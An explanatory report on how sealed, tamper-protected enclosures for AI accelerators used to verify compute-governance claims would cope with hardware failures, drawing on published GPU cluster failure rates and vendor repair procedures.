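# Hardware failures and repairs in sealed enclosures for AI chips

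## Why does broken hardware matter for sealed AI chips?

A sealed enclosure for AI chips is a closed boundary, around anything from a single chip to a whole room, that protects the hardware inside from physical tampering. Researchers in AI governance have proposed such enclosures as a way for a company or a state to prove how it uses its chips to someone who has no reason to trust its claims. But chips break, and technicians normally open a broken computer to deal with the fault, while a sealed enclosure is designed to make opening it hard, conspicuous or destructive. Designers therefore have to decide in advance what happens when a part inside fails.

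### From memory stack to cluster

An accelerator is a chip built for the large amounts of arithmetic that AI models need, together with its attached memory. The best-known kinds are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Most of the memory is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor in the same package for speed. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, a study of sealed enclosures for such chips, Petrie and Aarne (2025) report that Nvidia's H100 moves about 3 terabytes a second to and from its HBM, compared with 900 gigabytes a second over the links to neighbouring accelerators and 128 gigabytes a second over the general-purpose connection to the wider network. Because the HBM is inside the processor's package, data-centre technicians cannot swap out a faulty stack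 as they would a memory stick in a desktop PC, and they normally have to remove the stack and the processor together.

A server is a computer that holds a few accelerators along with ordinary processors (CPUs), network cards, power supplies and cooling. A rack is the cabinet that holds the servers, which in recent designs are flat trays. Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 rack, announced at the CES trade show in 2026, has 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs and, according to VentureBeat, encrypts all the data passing between them. A cluster is many racks on one network that can work on one job together. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) required their checking equipment to work for installations of around 100,000 accelerators or more.

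### What the enclosure protects, and for whom

AI chips are sealed to support a governance guarantee, which is a claim about how chips are or can be used that another party relies on. Examples are "We trained no model with more than a certain amount of computation" and "These chips are still in the country we sold them to." The party that operates the hardware and makes the claim is the prover, and the party that checks it is the verifier. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, use these terms mainly for states, and point out that under some agreements each state would have to be both prover and verifier. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider the hardest case, in which the United States and China check each other and either might use a state's resources to cheat. Ammann and Dalrymple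 consider a milder case in *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, where they see a market among AI developers who want to make credible claims about their models while keeping their methods secret.

Much of the checking would rely on attestation, a statement about a device's identity and software that the device signs with a private key stored inside it. A verifier can check the signature remotely, but the check is reliable only while the key stays inside the device. Someone who extracts the key can forge statements from any machine, so a chip that has supposedly never left one country could be running in another. Someone who rewires the hardware around the key may get valid-looking signatures on false claims without extracting it. Both attacks require physical access, which is why the chips would be sealed in an enclosure.

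The most developed proposal is flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) would put each AI chip, or several of them, in an enclosure with a "guarantee processor", a small, auditable chip that sits between the accelerator and outside systems, monitors what goes in and out, and signs claims about it. The enclosure would also hold all of the accelerator's memory, so any memory fault would occur behind the seal.

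### What happens when a technician opens it

A tamper-evident enclosure leaves a detectable trace when somebody gets in. If a technician cuts a numbered seal on a server lid to reach a failed part, the chips keep working with their keys intact, but the next inspector finds the broken seal and has to work out what the technician did inside. A tamper-responsive enclosure erases the chip's secrets when it detects an intrusion, and may also destroy the chip, for instance by discharging a capacitor through it. If the same technician drills into the lid, the drill severs a fine conductive mesh in the wall, which changes the mesh's electrical resistance and triggers a battery-powered circuit that erases the secrets. The mesh breaks in the same way whether the person drilling wants to replace a fan or plant a probe.

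The kind of tamper protection a verifier needs depends on the claim. Petrie and Aarne think tamper evidence is enough for claims about what chips have already done, as long as nobody could tamper with many of them unnoticed. For claims about what chips will do, the enclosure has to disable the accelerator before an intruder can bypass the guarantee, because a prover who no longer cares about getting caught could break the seals and carry on computing.

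Somewhere between the two lies the physical unclonable function, or PUF: a physical feature whose random variations identify an object or yield a secret key. If the enclosure wall is itself the PUF, the device measures the wall and computes its key from the result. A hole in the wall spoils the measurement and the key is gone, so the device can no longer sign attestations or decrypt its stored data. An honest repair that disturbs the wall would cost the key as well. Somebody would then have to measure the closed enclosure afresh and register a new key with the verifier. (That is a consequence of how the mechanism works; it does not come from experience with AI hardware.)

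There is very little experience with running sealed governance enclosures at cluster scale. Web searches found no field trials, including any from 2026. In April 2026, Cankaya and colleagues listed tamper-proof accelerator enclosures among "proposed solutions". The company TamperSec says that it develops secure enclosures for AI hardware, in a job advertisement that jonathan h posted on the forum LessWrong. The advertisement is evidence only of development work.

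The closest existing devices to sealed AI chips are cryptographic coprocessors, small devices that protect keys for banks and similar users. When Petrie and Aarne wrote, four devices on sale, from IBM and Private Machines, held the top rating under FIPS 140, the American standard for such hardware. The same protection would have to fit around accelerators that give off as much as 1,200 watts each. Claims about repairing sealed AI hardware therefore rely on analogy with these security devices, the failure records of ordinary clusters, data centres that companies have sealed for other reasons, and nuclear safeguards.

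### Bigger enclosures are easier to build and likelier to hold something broken

The technical volume of the flexHEG report, its second part, describes a conflict between sealing and repair. For security, Petrie and Aarne would prefer that nobody could reopen an enclosure once it is shut, but each accelerator added raises the odds that something inside will break or need servicing. They argue that a larger enclosure is probably faster to design and deploy, because it need not fit tightly around a particular chip. It can take the standard dimensions of a server tray or rack, or even be the entire data centre. However, they also note that an attacker who defeats a large enclosure gets many accelerators at once and has more surface to search for a flaw.

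The first part of the argument is simple probability. Let *p* be the chance that any one accelerator fails during some period, and suppose that failures are independent. An enclosure with *n* accelerators then holds at least one dead one with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If each accelerator has a 1% chance of failing (*p* = 1%), an enclosure around eight accelerators has about an 8% chance of containing a failure, and an enclosure around a rack of 72 has about a 52% chance. The 1% is illustrative; real failure rates have been published for large clusters.

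Larger enclosures don't cause more failures, but they seal more healthy hardware in with each failed chip. In a cluster of 1,000 such racks, 720 of the 72,000 accelerators fail regardless of enclosure size. If each accelerator has its own enclosure, no healthy ones are sealed in with the failed ones. With rack-sized enclosures, opening the roughly 515 racks that contain at least one failure would expose about 36,000 working accelerators.

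The formula also counts only accelerators, although other parts in the enclosure can fail. An enclosure around a whole rack contains fans, cables, power supplies and network switches, which technicians could replace without touching the seal if the enclosure surrounded only the chip. For liquid-cooled chips, one option Petrie and Aarne consider is a closed loop of coolant inside the enclosure that passes its heat to a second loop at the wall. This avoids running pipes through the enclosure wall, but whatever drives the inner loop has to last as long as the seal. The tamper sensors and their battery can also fail, and if the design destroys the chip when it detects tampering, a false alarm is a hardware failure too.

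An enclosure the size of a whole data centre cannot realistically stay closed, because people have to go in. Its boundary has to be secured with doors, guards and cameras instead. The talk *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* proposes a similar arrangement, with attestation across the whole facility, access controls, and tamper-evident cameras that third parties could look through. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* also proposes a design that makes guarding and inspection a prerequisite and does not rely on seals, PUFs or signing keys as the only layer of defence.

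Petrie and Aarne do not really resolve the conflict. One of their design goals is that an enclosure should not make accelerators much less reliable, which they say can be achieved through either regular maintenance or a configuration that tolerates partial failure. An enclosure that never opens rules out regular maintenance. They think a large unopenable enclosure would be feasible if failures that needed attention were extremely rare. Harack and colleagues don't expect failures to be that rare, remarking that AI chips "often have issues".

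### One dead memory stack, three ways

When a part fails in a sealed enclosure, the operator can open the enclosure to repair it and then reseal it, leave the part in place and run on the rest, or discard the whole unit. For example, one HBM stack in a sealed rack of 72 accelerators might begin to return errors that the built-in error correction cannot fix. A training job would stop, and the operator's software would trace the fault to one accelerator.

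One option is for the operator to open the rack while an inspector watches. Harack and colleagues envisage the verifier's inspectors working intensively when a facility first comes under verification and returning later on request, for example when the prover wants to replace failed hardware. A technician slides out the tray and replaces the smallest assembly that can be swapped on site. If the memory has failed, this means discarding a working processor with it, and perhaps healthy neighbours too if several accelerators share a board. The swap brings in a new part that the verifier has to vet and takes out an old part that may still hold secrets. It also puts the other accelerators within reach of someone with tools. The inspector then closes the rack and records a new reference state for later checks, such as the numbers on the new seals or a new PUF measurement.

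If the rack is tamper-responsive, somebody must also switch the response off beforehand or install new keys afterwards. An authorised way to switch it off would be useful to an attacker. Harack and colleagues leave open how much this supervision would cost, and call for further work on the overhead of having inspectors present for all hardware work on chips.

Fail-in-place means leaving the dead part inside and keeping the enclosure sealed. The operator disables the accelerator with the bad stack and restarts the job on the remaining 71, or with a spare in its place if the builder included any. The verifier still needs to know that the disabled accelerator is really off and not doing undeclared work, and Harack and colleagues suggest that the surrounding hardware might be able to show this. The rack loses capacity with each further fault, and fail-in-place doesn't help when the failed part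 is one that everything else depends on.

The same group's most speculative design puts small data centres in sealed shipping containers, which a military could move without revealing their location. When something in a container breaks, operators must either leave it unrepaired or send the whole container back to a verification facility, which involves downtime, transport and reinspection. The group advises planning for a certain rate of malfunction and including enough excess capacity to make these trips rare.

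Discarding a broken unit is the simplest option for security, because no one ever has to open the enclosure for repairs. If the enclosure holds a single accelerator, this wastes little, since the operator would have replaced the processor along with its memory anyway. If it holds a whole rack, one failed memory stack means scrapping 71 working accelerators.

As a rough guide, Petrie and Aarne suggest developers would accept extra costs of 1–2% in typical circumstances, 5% if regulation required it, and 20% with high-level political backing. If the racks were the whole cost of the data centre and the period in the formula were their working life, discarding every rack with a failed accelerator would add less than 20% only if fewer than about one accelerator in 320 failed over that life. Staying under 5% would require fewer than about one in 1,400 to fail.

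## How often does hardware fail in large AI clusters?

Operators rarely publish how many of their accelerators fail. They are more likely to publish how often their training jobs stop, because each stop delays training. Training a large model normally requires thousands of accelerators to work in lockstep, so when one stops working, the whole job halts and restarts from its last checkpoint, a saved copy of the half-trained model. Each halt counts as an interruption, whether or not anything needs repair.

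Interruption counts are therefore only a rough guide to repairs. They include many faults that disappear when the operator restarts the machine, and they omit some failures that need repair. For example, a server with a spare power supply keeps running when one supply dies, but technicians still have to repair it.

### What stopped Meta's 32,000-GPU job

The largest recent record comes from Meta. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma et al., 2026) reports an average of 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day in a recurring training job on about 32,000 GPUs. If each server held eight GPUs, as is usual for this class of machine, the job ran on about 4,000 servers and was interrupted roughly nine times a day. At that rate, the 678 interruptions the paper classifies would cover about 74 days of training. The job still spent 95–97% of its time on useful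 work.

| Cause | Interruptions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| High-bandwidth memory (HBM) | 155 | 22.9% |
| PCIe devices | 122 | 18.0% |
| Timeouts in communication between GPUs | 61 | 9.0% |
| Faulty GPU compute | 50 | 7.4% |
| Software bugs | 48 | 7.1% |
| Host maintenance | 42 | 6.2% |
| Operating-system kernel faults | 39 | 5.8% |
| System reboots | 38 | 5.6% |
| Numerical errors and silent data corruption | 37 | 5.5% |
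| Network switches and cables | 36 | 5.3% |
| Solid-state drives | 30 | 4.4% |
| On-chip GPU memory | 8 | 1.2% |
| Everything else, including unknown causes | 12 | 1.8% |

PCIe connects a server's CPUs to its GPUs, network cards and drives, so a fault in the PCIe row may be in any of several parts. Faults in HBM, GPU compute and on-chip memory, all of which are inside the accelerator package, together account for 31% of the interruptions. Most of the rest arose elsewhere in the server, in the network or in software.

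Salpekar and colleagues attribute 78% of the interruptions to hardware, but that figure is hard to reproduce from their table. The rows that name a physical part add up to 60%, or 65% with silent data corruption (wrong results without an error message). The other 13 points must come from rows such as host maintenance, reboots or timeouts, whose labels don't specify the cause. Physical failures therefore probably account for between 60% and 78% of the interruptions.

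The ranking of failure causes has also changed within Meta. Faulty GPU compute used to be the leading cause, but it fell to fourth after engineers fixed particular failure modes and began aggressively removing malfunctioning GPUs from the job. HBM faults are now the leading cause, followed by PCIe faults, which were negligible in the previous version of the job.

### Rates on other clusters

Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reports failures in a much smaller cluster with newer chips. Five organisations jointly ran its 63 servers, which held 504 Nvidia B200 GPUs, to train a language model, using Lablup's software to schedule jobs. The cluster had 17 failure events in 55 days, or 4.9 per 1,000 servers per day. That is about twice Meta's rate, but with so few events the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 8.

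The failure rate also depends on what counts as a failure. When Lablup's engineers listed each affected server separately, the 17 events became 21 failures, or 6.1 per 1,000 servers per day. Over 1,294 hours on 60 servers, 23 training runs ended abnormally, a rate of 7.1 per 1,000 servers per day. All three measures are reasonable and cover the same machines over much the same weeks, but the highest rate is almost 50% higher than the lowest.

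The most often quoted older figure comes from Meta's training of Llama 3 405B. Lablup recounts that the run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on up to 16,384 H100 GPUs, and that hardware caused most of them. That is about one interruption every three hours, or about 3.8 per 1,000 servers per day at eight GPUs per server.

*Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) covers a longer period, with 11 months of data from two Meta research clusters of A100 GPUs, the generation before the H100. RSC-1 had about 16,000 GPUs and RSC-2 about 8,000. The study counted a failure if a server went down while running a job on more than 128 GPUs, or if such a job failed and an automatic health check raised a critical alarm around the time the job ended. RSC-1 had 6.50 failures per 1,000 servers per day, and RSC-2 had 2.34.

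| Cluster | Accelerators | Events counted | Events per 1,000 servers per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's recurring job (Salpekar and colleagues) | about 32,000 GPUs | interruptions | 2.3 |
| B200 cluster (Lablup) | 504 B200s | failure events | 4.9 |
| Llama 3 training (Meta, via Lablup) | up to 16,384 H100s | unexpected interruptions | 3.8 |
| RSC-1 (Kokolis and colleagues) | about 16,000 A100s | failures in jobs over 128 GPUs | 6.5 |
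| RSC-2 (Kokolis and colleagues) | about 8,000 A100s | failures in jobs over 128 GPUs | 2.3 |

Meta's 2026 rate is about 40% below the Llama 3 rate, and Meta's engineers describe work that they think reduced GPU faults. The drop may not reflect a general improvement, though, because RSC-2 had already reached the same rate on older chips. RSC-1 and RSC-2 belonged to the same company and followed the same design template, yet RSC-1's rate was nearly three times as high, a bigger gap than the one between Llama 3 and the 2026 job. Kokolis and colleagues suspect that the jobs on RSC-1 put a heavier load on the GPUs. Technicians also replaced GPUs on RSC-1 at about three times the rate on RSC-2, so interruptions and replacements rose together in this case at least.

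All these rates are per server, a unit that may be becoming outdated. Kokolis and colleagues expected Nvidia's GB200, which links the GPUs of a whole rack into one system, to change the unit of repair from the server to the rack. Scaling a per-server rate up to the number of GPUs in such a rack would leave out any faults that the shared switches and cabling add.

### One failure every 18 minutes

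Salpekar and colleagues give a failure rate of one every 18 minutes for a cluster of 100,000 GPUs. Recovery took up to 10 minutes at that size, so a conventional training job could do useful work for as little as 8 of every 18 minutes, or 44% of the time. They therefore developed a training method that lets most of the job continue during a recovery.

The figure does not follow from their rate for the 32,000-GPU job. If failures strike servers independently, the average time between failures is

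1 / (*N* × *r*),

where *N* is the number of servers and *r* is the failure rate per server. Kokolis and colleagues compared this formula with real jobs on RSC-1 and found a close match from 4 to 512 servers. With 12,500 servers of eight GPUs each and 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, the formula gives one interruption every 50 minutes.

An 18-minute interval implies 6.4 failures per 1,000 servers per day, almost exactly what Kokolis and colleagues measured on RSC-1. This may be a coincidence, because a cluster of 100,000 GPUs spans several buildings and needs more network equipment, so perhaps its servers really do fail nearly three times as often. Salpekar and colleagues describe the figure as an estimate in one place and as production data in another, so it is unclear how much of it was measured. Lablup quotes an estimate by Erben and colleagues of roughly one failure every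 30 minutes for 100,000 GPUs, and the Llama 3 rate implies the same interval.

The published intervals of 18 and 30 minutes, and the 50 minutes that Meta's newest rate implies, differ largely because they are scaled up from clusters with different reliability. For an installation with 100,000 GPUs, they correspond to between about 29 and 80 interruptions a day.

### Memory got worse, other parts got better

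The best comparison of two GPU generations is *Story of Two GPUs* (Cui, Patke and colleagues, 2025). It examined error logs from 448 A100s over 895 days and 608 H100s over 146 days on Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois. The H100s were part of Nvidia's GH200, a module that joins the GPU to a CPU, so they may not behave exactly like H100s in ordinary servers.

Memory chips occasionally flip a bit. Error-correcting code repairs a single flipped bit, but it can only detect two flipped bits in the same piece of data, which leaves the GPU with an uncorrectable error. The GPU then tries to stop the program using the bad data before the error spreads, and marks the faulty row of memory so that a spare row can replace it at the next reset. NVIDIA lists error containment and row remapping among the recovery features of its Ampere, Hopper and Blackwell chip families, which include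 the A100, H100 and B200 respectively.

An H100 on Delta had an uncorrectable memory error about once every 89,000 hours, or ten years. For an A100 the interval was about 283,000 hours, or 32 years. Most of this difference comes from the amount of memory. Each H100 had 96 gigabytes and each A100 had 40, and per gigabyte the H100's interval was only 24% shorter. Both chips can remap at most 512 faulty memory rows to spare ones, even though the H100 has more memory. Cui and colleagues recorded eight failed remappings on the H100s and none on the A100s, although they watched the A100s for six times as long.

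These counts are small, with 24 uncorrectable errors on the H100s and 34 on the A100s. Meta's data suggest that Delta's H100s may have been unlucky or new. If 22.9% of Meta's 2.3 daily interruptions per 1,000 servers came from HBM, each GPU caused an HBM interruption about once in 365,000 hours, a quarter as often as Delta's H100s had uncorrectable errors. However, Meta removes suspect GPUs aggressively, which would lower its rate, and it counted interruptions rather than uncorrectable errors.

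Other parts of the GPU became much more reliable on Delta. The A100s logged 3,857 errors in a small control processor on the GPU and 1,922 on NVLink, the fast connection between neighbouring GPUs. The H100s logged three errors in the control processor and none on NVLink. Cui and colleagues credit tighter packaging and better driver software. The improvement in NVLink did not carry over to Lablup's B200s, where NVLink errors were the largest identified category, with 5 of the 17 events. At ByteDance, memory errors were the largest category, at 38.9% of failures across clusters of more than 10,000 GPUs, according to a breakdown that Lablup reproduces. Memory is a reasonable guess for the part that will fail first in a sealed enclosure, but the ranking in one generation of hardware does not reliably predict the ranking in the next.

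### An interruption is not a repair

When a GPU reports an error, the operator normally tries the simplest remedy first. Lablup sorts the error codes on its cluster by the remedy each one requires. Restarting the training session is enough after a memory error that the GPU has contained. NVLink errors and a control processor that has stopped responding require a GPU reset. If the GPU has "fallen off the bus", meaning that the server can no longer reach it, the operator reboots the whole server. Ten of the 17 failure events fit one of these descriptions, and an operator could attempt any of these remedies over the network.

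The remedy sometimes fails. One of Lablup's servers lost a GPU to NVLink and bus faults on 20 October 2025 and again on 9 November, then had a control-processor failure on 29 November. Perhaps for this reason, Lablup's advice on the bus fault is inconsistent. It prescribes a reboot in its table but later recommends that operators stop retrying and contact support.

Even an error that needs no repair can take a machine out of service for most of a day. On Delta, an uncorrectable memory error killed a user's job and kept the server down for 19 hours, until the server was reset and a row of memory remapped. A reboot usually cleared Meta's kernel faults, and the engineers could not always tell whether hardware or software had caused them. Many of Meta's drive failures, which the statistics count as hardware failures, came from a firmware bug that locked the drives into read-only mode.

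Communication timeouts are particularly hard to interpret. Kokolis and colleagues explain that a GPU reports a timeout after waiting several minutes for others to finish a joint step, so the GPU reporting it is often working properly. The cause may be a broken network link, a stuck server or a mistake in the user's program. Salpekar and colleagues built a tool that traces which GPUs are waiting for which others, and tested it by deliberately causing about 1,500 failures. It identified the right server in 97.8% of cases and narrowed the rest to a few candidates. A wrong diagnosis wastes some of a technician's time on any server, and if the server is sealed, it could also mean breaking the seal on a working machine.

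On Delta, critical errors far outnumbered GPU replacements. Cui and colleagues counted 14,821 critical errors on the A100s over 895 days, during which the operators replaced four A100s because they would not start up. The H100s had 1,821 errors and two replacements, both for memory faults. Much of the gap between errors and replacements comes from errors in the GPU's memory management unit, which make up 60% of the A100 errors and 95% of the H100 errors. A user's program can trigger these errors with an invalid memory access.

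The operators replaced A100s at a rate of about 0.4% a year and H100s at about 0.8% a year. Both figures are imprecise. With two replacements in 146 days, the H100 rate could easily be as low as 0.1% or as high as 3%. Delta's GPUs were busy only about half the time, whereas Lablup's ran at over 99% during stable training. The replacement rates exclude GPUs that failed in testing before the cluster opened, as well as every other component in the server.

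Even these low failure rates are too high to justify scrapping a whole rack when one accelerator fails. Discarding 72-accelerator racks would add 20% to costs if one in 320 accelerators failed over a working life. Four replacements among 448 A100s within two and a half years is one in 112, already well above that threshold.

Technicians also replace some GPUs that never reported an error code. One such GPU in Lablup's cluster remapped 254 rows of memory in 55 days, all because of errors that the hardware had corrected itself, and was replaced when the server stopped recognising it. Nobody renewed the GPU licences after hardware was replaced, so the repaired servers could not rejoin the cluster until someone noticed.

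### Silent data corruption

In a training job, silent data corruption may show up as a value that is no longer a number, or as a model that performs worse than expected in evaluation. By then, the faulty chip may have been contributing errors for a while.

Meta traced the 37 interruptions in this category to just seven servers. Each investigation took from several hours to several days. In one case, 32 adjacent parameters in a two-trillion-parameter model jumped by more than ten million. Salpekar and colleagues identified the server responsible for those parameters and confirmed the fault with diagnostic tools. They have since built a test that repeats the same training steps with all randomness switched off, so that a healthy server produces identical results each time and a faulty one eventually produces a different result.

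In 2024, Kokolis and colleagues left silent corruption out of their analysis, noting that it rarely prompted complaints from users of the research clusters. Silent corruption caused 5.5% of the interruptions in the later job. Chips have not necessarily become less reliable, because engineers who look for silent corruption will find more of it, and a huge job gives one bad server more chances to do visible damage.

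Unlike ordinary failures, silent corruption could make an honest operator of sealed hardware look dishonest. If a verifier checks a prover's claims by repeating part of a computation and comparing the results, a chip that is silently wrong would produce a mismatch, and the verifier could not at first tell whether the operator was dishonest or had a bad chip. This is an inference from how the fault works, and none of the cluster studies tested it. Meta's engineers needed up to several days to find such a chip, even with full access to their own machines.

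### New machines and bad machines

Failures are most common when a cluster is new. On Delta, critical errors occurred every 0.15 hours on average during the testing period, while the operators were still replacing defective parts and fixing software. Once the system was in regular operation, the average interval on the A100s rose to 1.4 hours. Cui and colleagues compare this with the "bathtub" curve of reliability engineering, in which failure rates start high, fall, and eventually rise again as parts wear out. They found no clear trend over the following two and a half years. Their record may well be too short to show the later rise, and the other clusters' records cover less than a year each.

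A few defective chips can produce most of the early errors. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan et al., 2025), an earlier version of the Delta study, reports more than 38,000 memory errors that the GPUs failed to contain. Over 90% came from a handful of GPUs, mostly during testing. One such error went on for 17 days because nobody was monitoring for it. These early errors are a strong reason to run hardware hard for some weeks before sealing it, although how much that helps depends on how many weak parts show errors in that time.

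Some servers keep failing long after the testing period. Kokolis and colleagues use the term "lemon nodes" for servers that repeatedly make jobs fail but pass the normal health checks. Using signals such as the number of repair tickets and how often each server had dropped out of service, they found 40 lemon nodes. Of these, 24 were on RSC-1, where they made up 1.2% of the servers but affected 13% of each day's jobs. Finding and removing lemon nodes reduced the failure rate of jobs on 512 or more GPUs from 14% to 4%.

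The GPU was the root cause in 28.2% of the lemons, ordinary server memory in 20.5%, and PCIe faults in 15.4%. The rest had problems with network cards, power supplies, start-up firmware or other parts. This matters for deciding where to draw the boundary of an enclosure, because one around the whole server would have sealed in all of these faults.

Lablup found a similar concentration. Its training jobs used 60 of 63 servers at a time, leaving three out, and the same three servers accounted for more than half of all exclusions over 73 days. Operators often kept a server out deliberately, by giving it a small separate job, because they suspected it was slowing the others down. At least two of these three servers had become slow without failing. In lockstep training, one slow server delays all the others, so an operator may want physical access to a machine that still passes simple tests.

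This clustering slightly favours sealed enclosures. The earlier formula for the chance that an enclosure contains a failure assumes that failures are independent. If some machines fail repeatedly, the same number of failures affects fewer enclosures. For example, Meta's 37 corruption incidents would have led its engineers to at most seven servers.

### The same cluster at different times

The failure rate within one cluster also varies from month to month, which a long-term average doesn't show. Kokolis and colleagues tracked the failure rate on RSC-1 for about a year, averaging over 30 days at a time to smooth out noise. It ranged from about 2.5 to 17.5 failures per 1,000 servers per day, or about 5 to 35 failures a day for 2,000 servers.

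The peaks had different causes, and only the last looks like a problem that needed physical repair. In late 2023, a bug in the GPU driver caused most of the failures until engineers fixed it. In spring 2024, the engineers added a health check for problems with connections to the file system, and this check began taking servers out of service. In early summer, a small number of machines produced a spate of faults on InfiniBand, the network that joins the servers.

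New health checks tended to raise the measured failure rate. Engineers usually added a check after someone reported a fault that the existing checks had missed, and they could then count failures that had probably been happening all along. A prover's measured failure rate therefore depends partly on how thoroughly the prover checks for faults. This would make it hard for a verifier to tell whether requests to open enclosures are suspiciously frequent, since the rate on RSC-1 varied sevenfold for reasons unrelated to tampering.

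## How often would a sealed enclosure have to be opened?

A fault requires opening the enclosure only if a technician has to fix it by hand and the broken part is behind the seal. Server makers' repair instructions help determine whether both conditions are met, because they list everything a technician takes apart to reach a given component.

### Getting to one dead GPU

In an air-cooled server with eight H100s, technicians can replace a single GPU. Under Dell's procedure, they shut the server down, unplug it and take off the cover. They then pull out the fan cage at the back, undo ten screws and slide out the tray that holds all eight GPUs, which takes two people to carry. Finally, they open the tray's lid, undo four screws on the failed GPU and lift it out with its heatsink. The other seven GPUs stay in their sockets, but the technicians have physical access to them throughout the job.

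For the older A100, the replaceable unit (the smallest assembly that technicians swap on site) is much bigger. Dell's technicians reach the board in the same way, remove eight GPU heatsinks and six more from the chips that link the GPUs, undo 16 screws and lift out the whole baseboard. Dell warns them not to remove any GPUs, because the new board comes with eight already attached. Replacing one failed A100 can therefore mean removing seven working ones too, and a verifier would have to vet eight new chips. The size of the replaceable unit is partly the manufacturer's choice, and it shrank from eight GPUs to one in a single generation.

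Liquid cooling adds plumbing that technicians can have to remove during a repair. Dell's *How to replace the GPU on a PowerEdge XE9640* has technicians take out the storage tray, unplug the system board and detach coolant hoses. They also unplug the intrusion switch, which detects when someone opens the case, so a legitimate repair on this server involves disconnecting the tamper sensor. Lenovo's *Parts list* for a liquid-cooled server with eight H100s or H200s reserves the GPU cold plates, the metal blocks that carry coolant over the chips, for trained service technicians. Lenovo's *Remove the water loop*, for boards with GB200 chips, includes cleaning the old heat-conducting material off the boards and cold plates.

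### Racks built from trays

The newer 72-GPU racks are easier to take apart. NVIDIA's GB200 rack has 18 compute trays, each with four GPUs and two CPUs, and nine switch trays that connect the GPUs to one another. The coolant pipes, cable cartridges and power distribution bar are at the back. The server maker QCT (2025) points out that the compute trays have no power supplies inside, and that their coolant connectors engage as the tray slides in. Each tray still has a fan to cool the drives and network cards.

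Lenovo's *Remove a compute tray* gives the full procedure for such a rack. A trained technician powers the tray down, slides it out onto a lifting machine, and covers its four NVLink connectors and two coolant connectors. The technician then blows the coolant out with compressed air for about five minutes, fills the tray with nitrogen, and attaches a tag with the date, the pressure and the technician's name. The equipment includes an air compressor, a pump, a nitrogen cylinder and a spill kit. Lenovo's *Remove an NVLink switch tray* and *Install compute tray* list much of the same equipment.

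Most repair work happens after the tray has left the rack, so a sealed rack would need to be open only long enough to swap trays, although the other 17 compute trays would be exposed in the meantime. If each tray were sealed instead, technicians could swap it without breaking any seal on site, but somebody would still have to open the tray elsewhere or scrap it.

NVIDIA says that a tray in its latest rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, must still go offline for maintenance, but that the new design cuts service time "by up to 18x". According to StorageReview's *NVIDIA Launches Vera Rubin Architecture at CES 2026*, assembling a tray of the previous model, the GB300, took about 100 minutes, so an 18-fold improvement would cut that to between five and six minutes. By July 2026, NVIDIA was claiming that assembly took one minute and that the tray had no cables, fans or hoses. Tom's Hardware's *Behind the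 scenes at Nvidia's Engineering SuperLab*, a first-hand report, mentions two cables and describes a demonstration in which a tray was assembled within minutes. None of these figures comes from repairs in a working data centre.

Faster servicing shortens each opening but doesn't reduce how often the enclosure has to be opened. CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* quotes an NVIDIA spokesperson as saying that racks keep running while technicians remove switch trays. That doesn't reduce the number of openings either, because if the seal surrounds the whole rack, technicians still have to break it to reach the tray. The rack's ability to send traffic around a dead switch probably helps more, because it lets the operator postpone the repair. Taking the fans out of the trays also helps, because it leaves fewer parts that can fail inside the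 enclosure.

### What could sit outside the seal

NVIDIA's lists of parts that customers may replace themselves give a first guess at which parts a seal could leave out. None of the lists includes GPUs. For the GB200 rack, NVIDIA (2025) lists only power supplies, the modules that manage them, and one type of solid-state drive, and customers have to contact NVIDIA about anything else. They can replace a power supply while the rack is running, because the rack has spares, but they have to shut down the compute tray to change a drive. The list for the DGX B200, a server with eight GPUs, also includes fans, network cards, memory modules and a battery, and the list is the same for the H100 and H200 versions.

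One item on the DGX lists, the Trusted Platform Module, clearly belongs inside a seal. Customers may replace this chip, which stores keys and measurements of the software that a computer started with. An operator who swapped it could interfere with any attestation that relied on it.

The table below sorts the main parts. The sorting is inferred from how the parts work, because nobody has published a trial of such a layout on AI hardware.

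| Part | Could it sit outside? | What that exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Power supplies | Yes | The power line, where someone can measure the chips' consumption or disturb their voltage |
| Fans | Yes, in air-cooled servers | Vents in the enclosure wall |
| Pumps and main coolant pipes | Yes | Pipe openings, and control over the chips' temperature |
| Drives | Yes, if the data on them is encrypted and authenticated | Stored data, which the operator could delete or replace with an older copy |
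| Network cards | Only with a check between them and the accelerators | Network traffic, and a possible route into memory |
| Cables and switches between enclosures | Yes, if the links are encrypted and authenticated | The volume and timing of traffic, and the ability to cut it |
| CPUs and system memory | Only if the guarantee doesn't depend on them | Unencrypted data and running software |
| Accelerators, baseboard, guarantee processor, tamper sensors | No | The hardware that the seal is there to protect |

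Power supplies are the easiest parts to move outside the enclosure, particularly in racks that already keep them on separate shelves. Moving them creates security risks, however. A chip's power consumption varies with its work, so precise measurements of it can reveal information about a computation or even a key, and a well-timed dip in voltage can make a chip skip a step. A sealed enclosure would need its own filtering and voltage sensors just inside the wall, and those can break too.

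Some experience with replacing fans comes from hardware security modules, which store cryptographic keys. The manufacturer Entrust puts the fan tray and power supplies of its nShield modules outside the security boundary so that customers can replace them without setting off the tamper response, according to its *Physical security of the HSM*. However, leaving the fan tray out for more than 30 minutes does trigger a tamper event, according to Entrust's *HSM maintenance*. Entrust also fits baffles behind the vents to stop anyone pushing an object through them, and places the boundary for its formal security rating around a smaller module inside the box.

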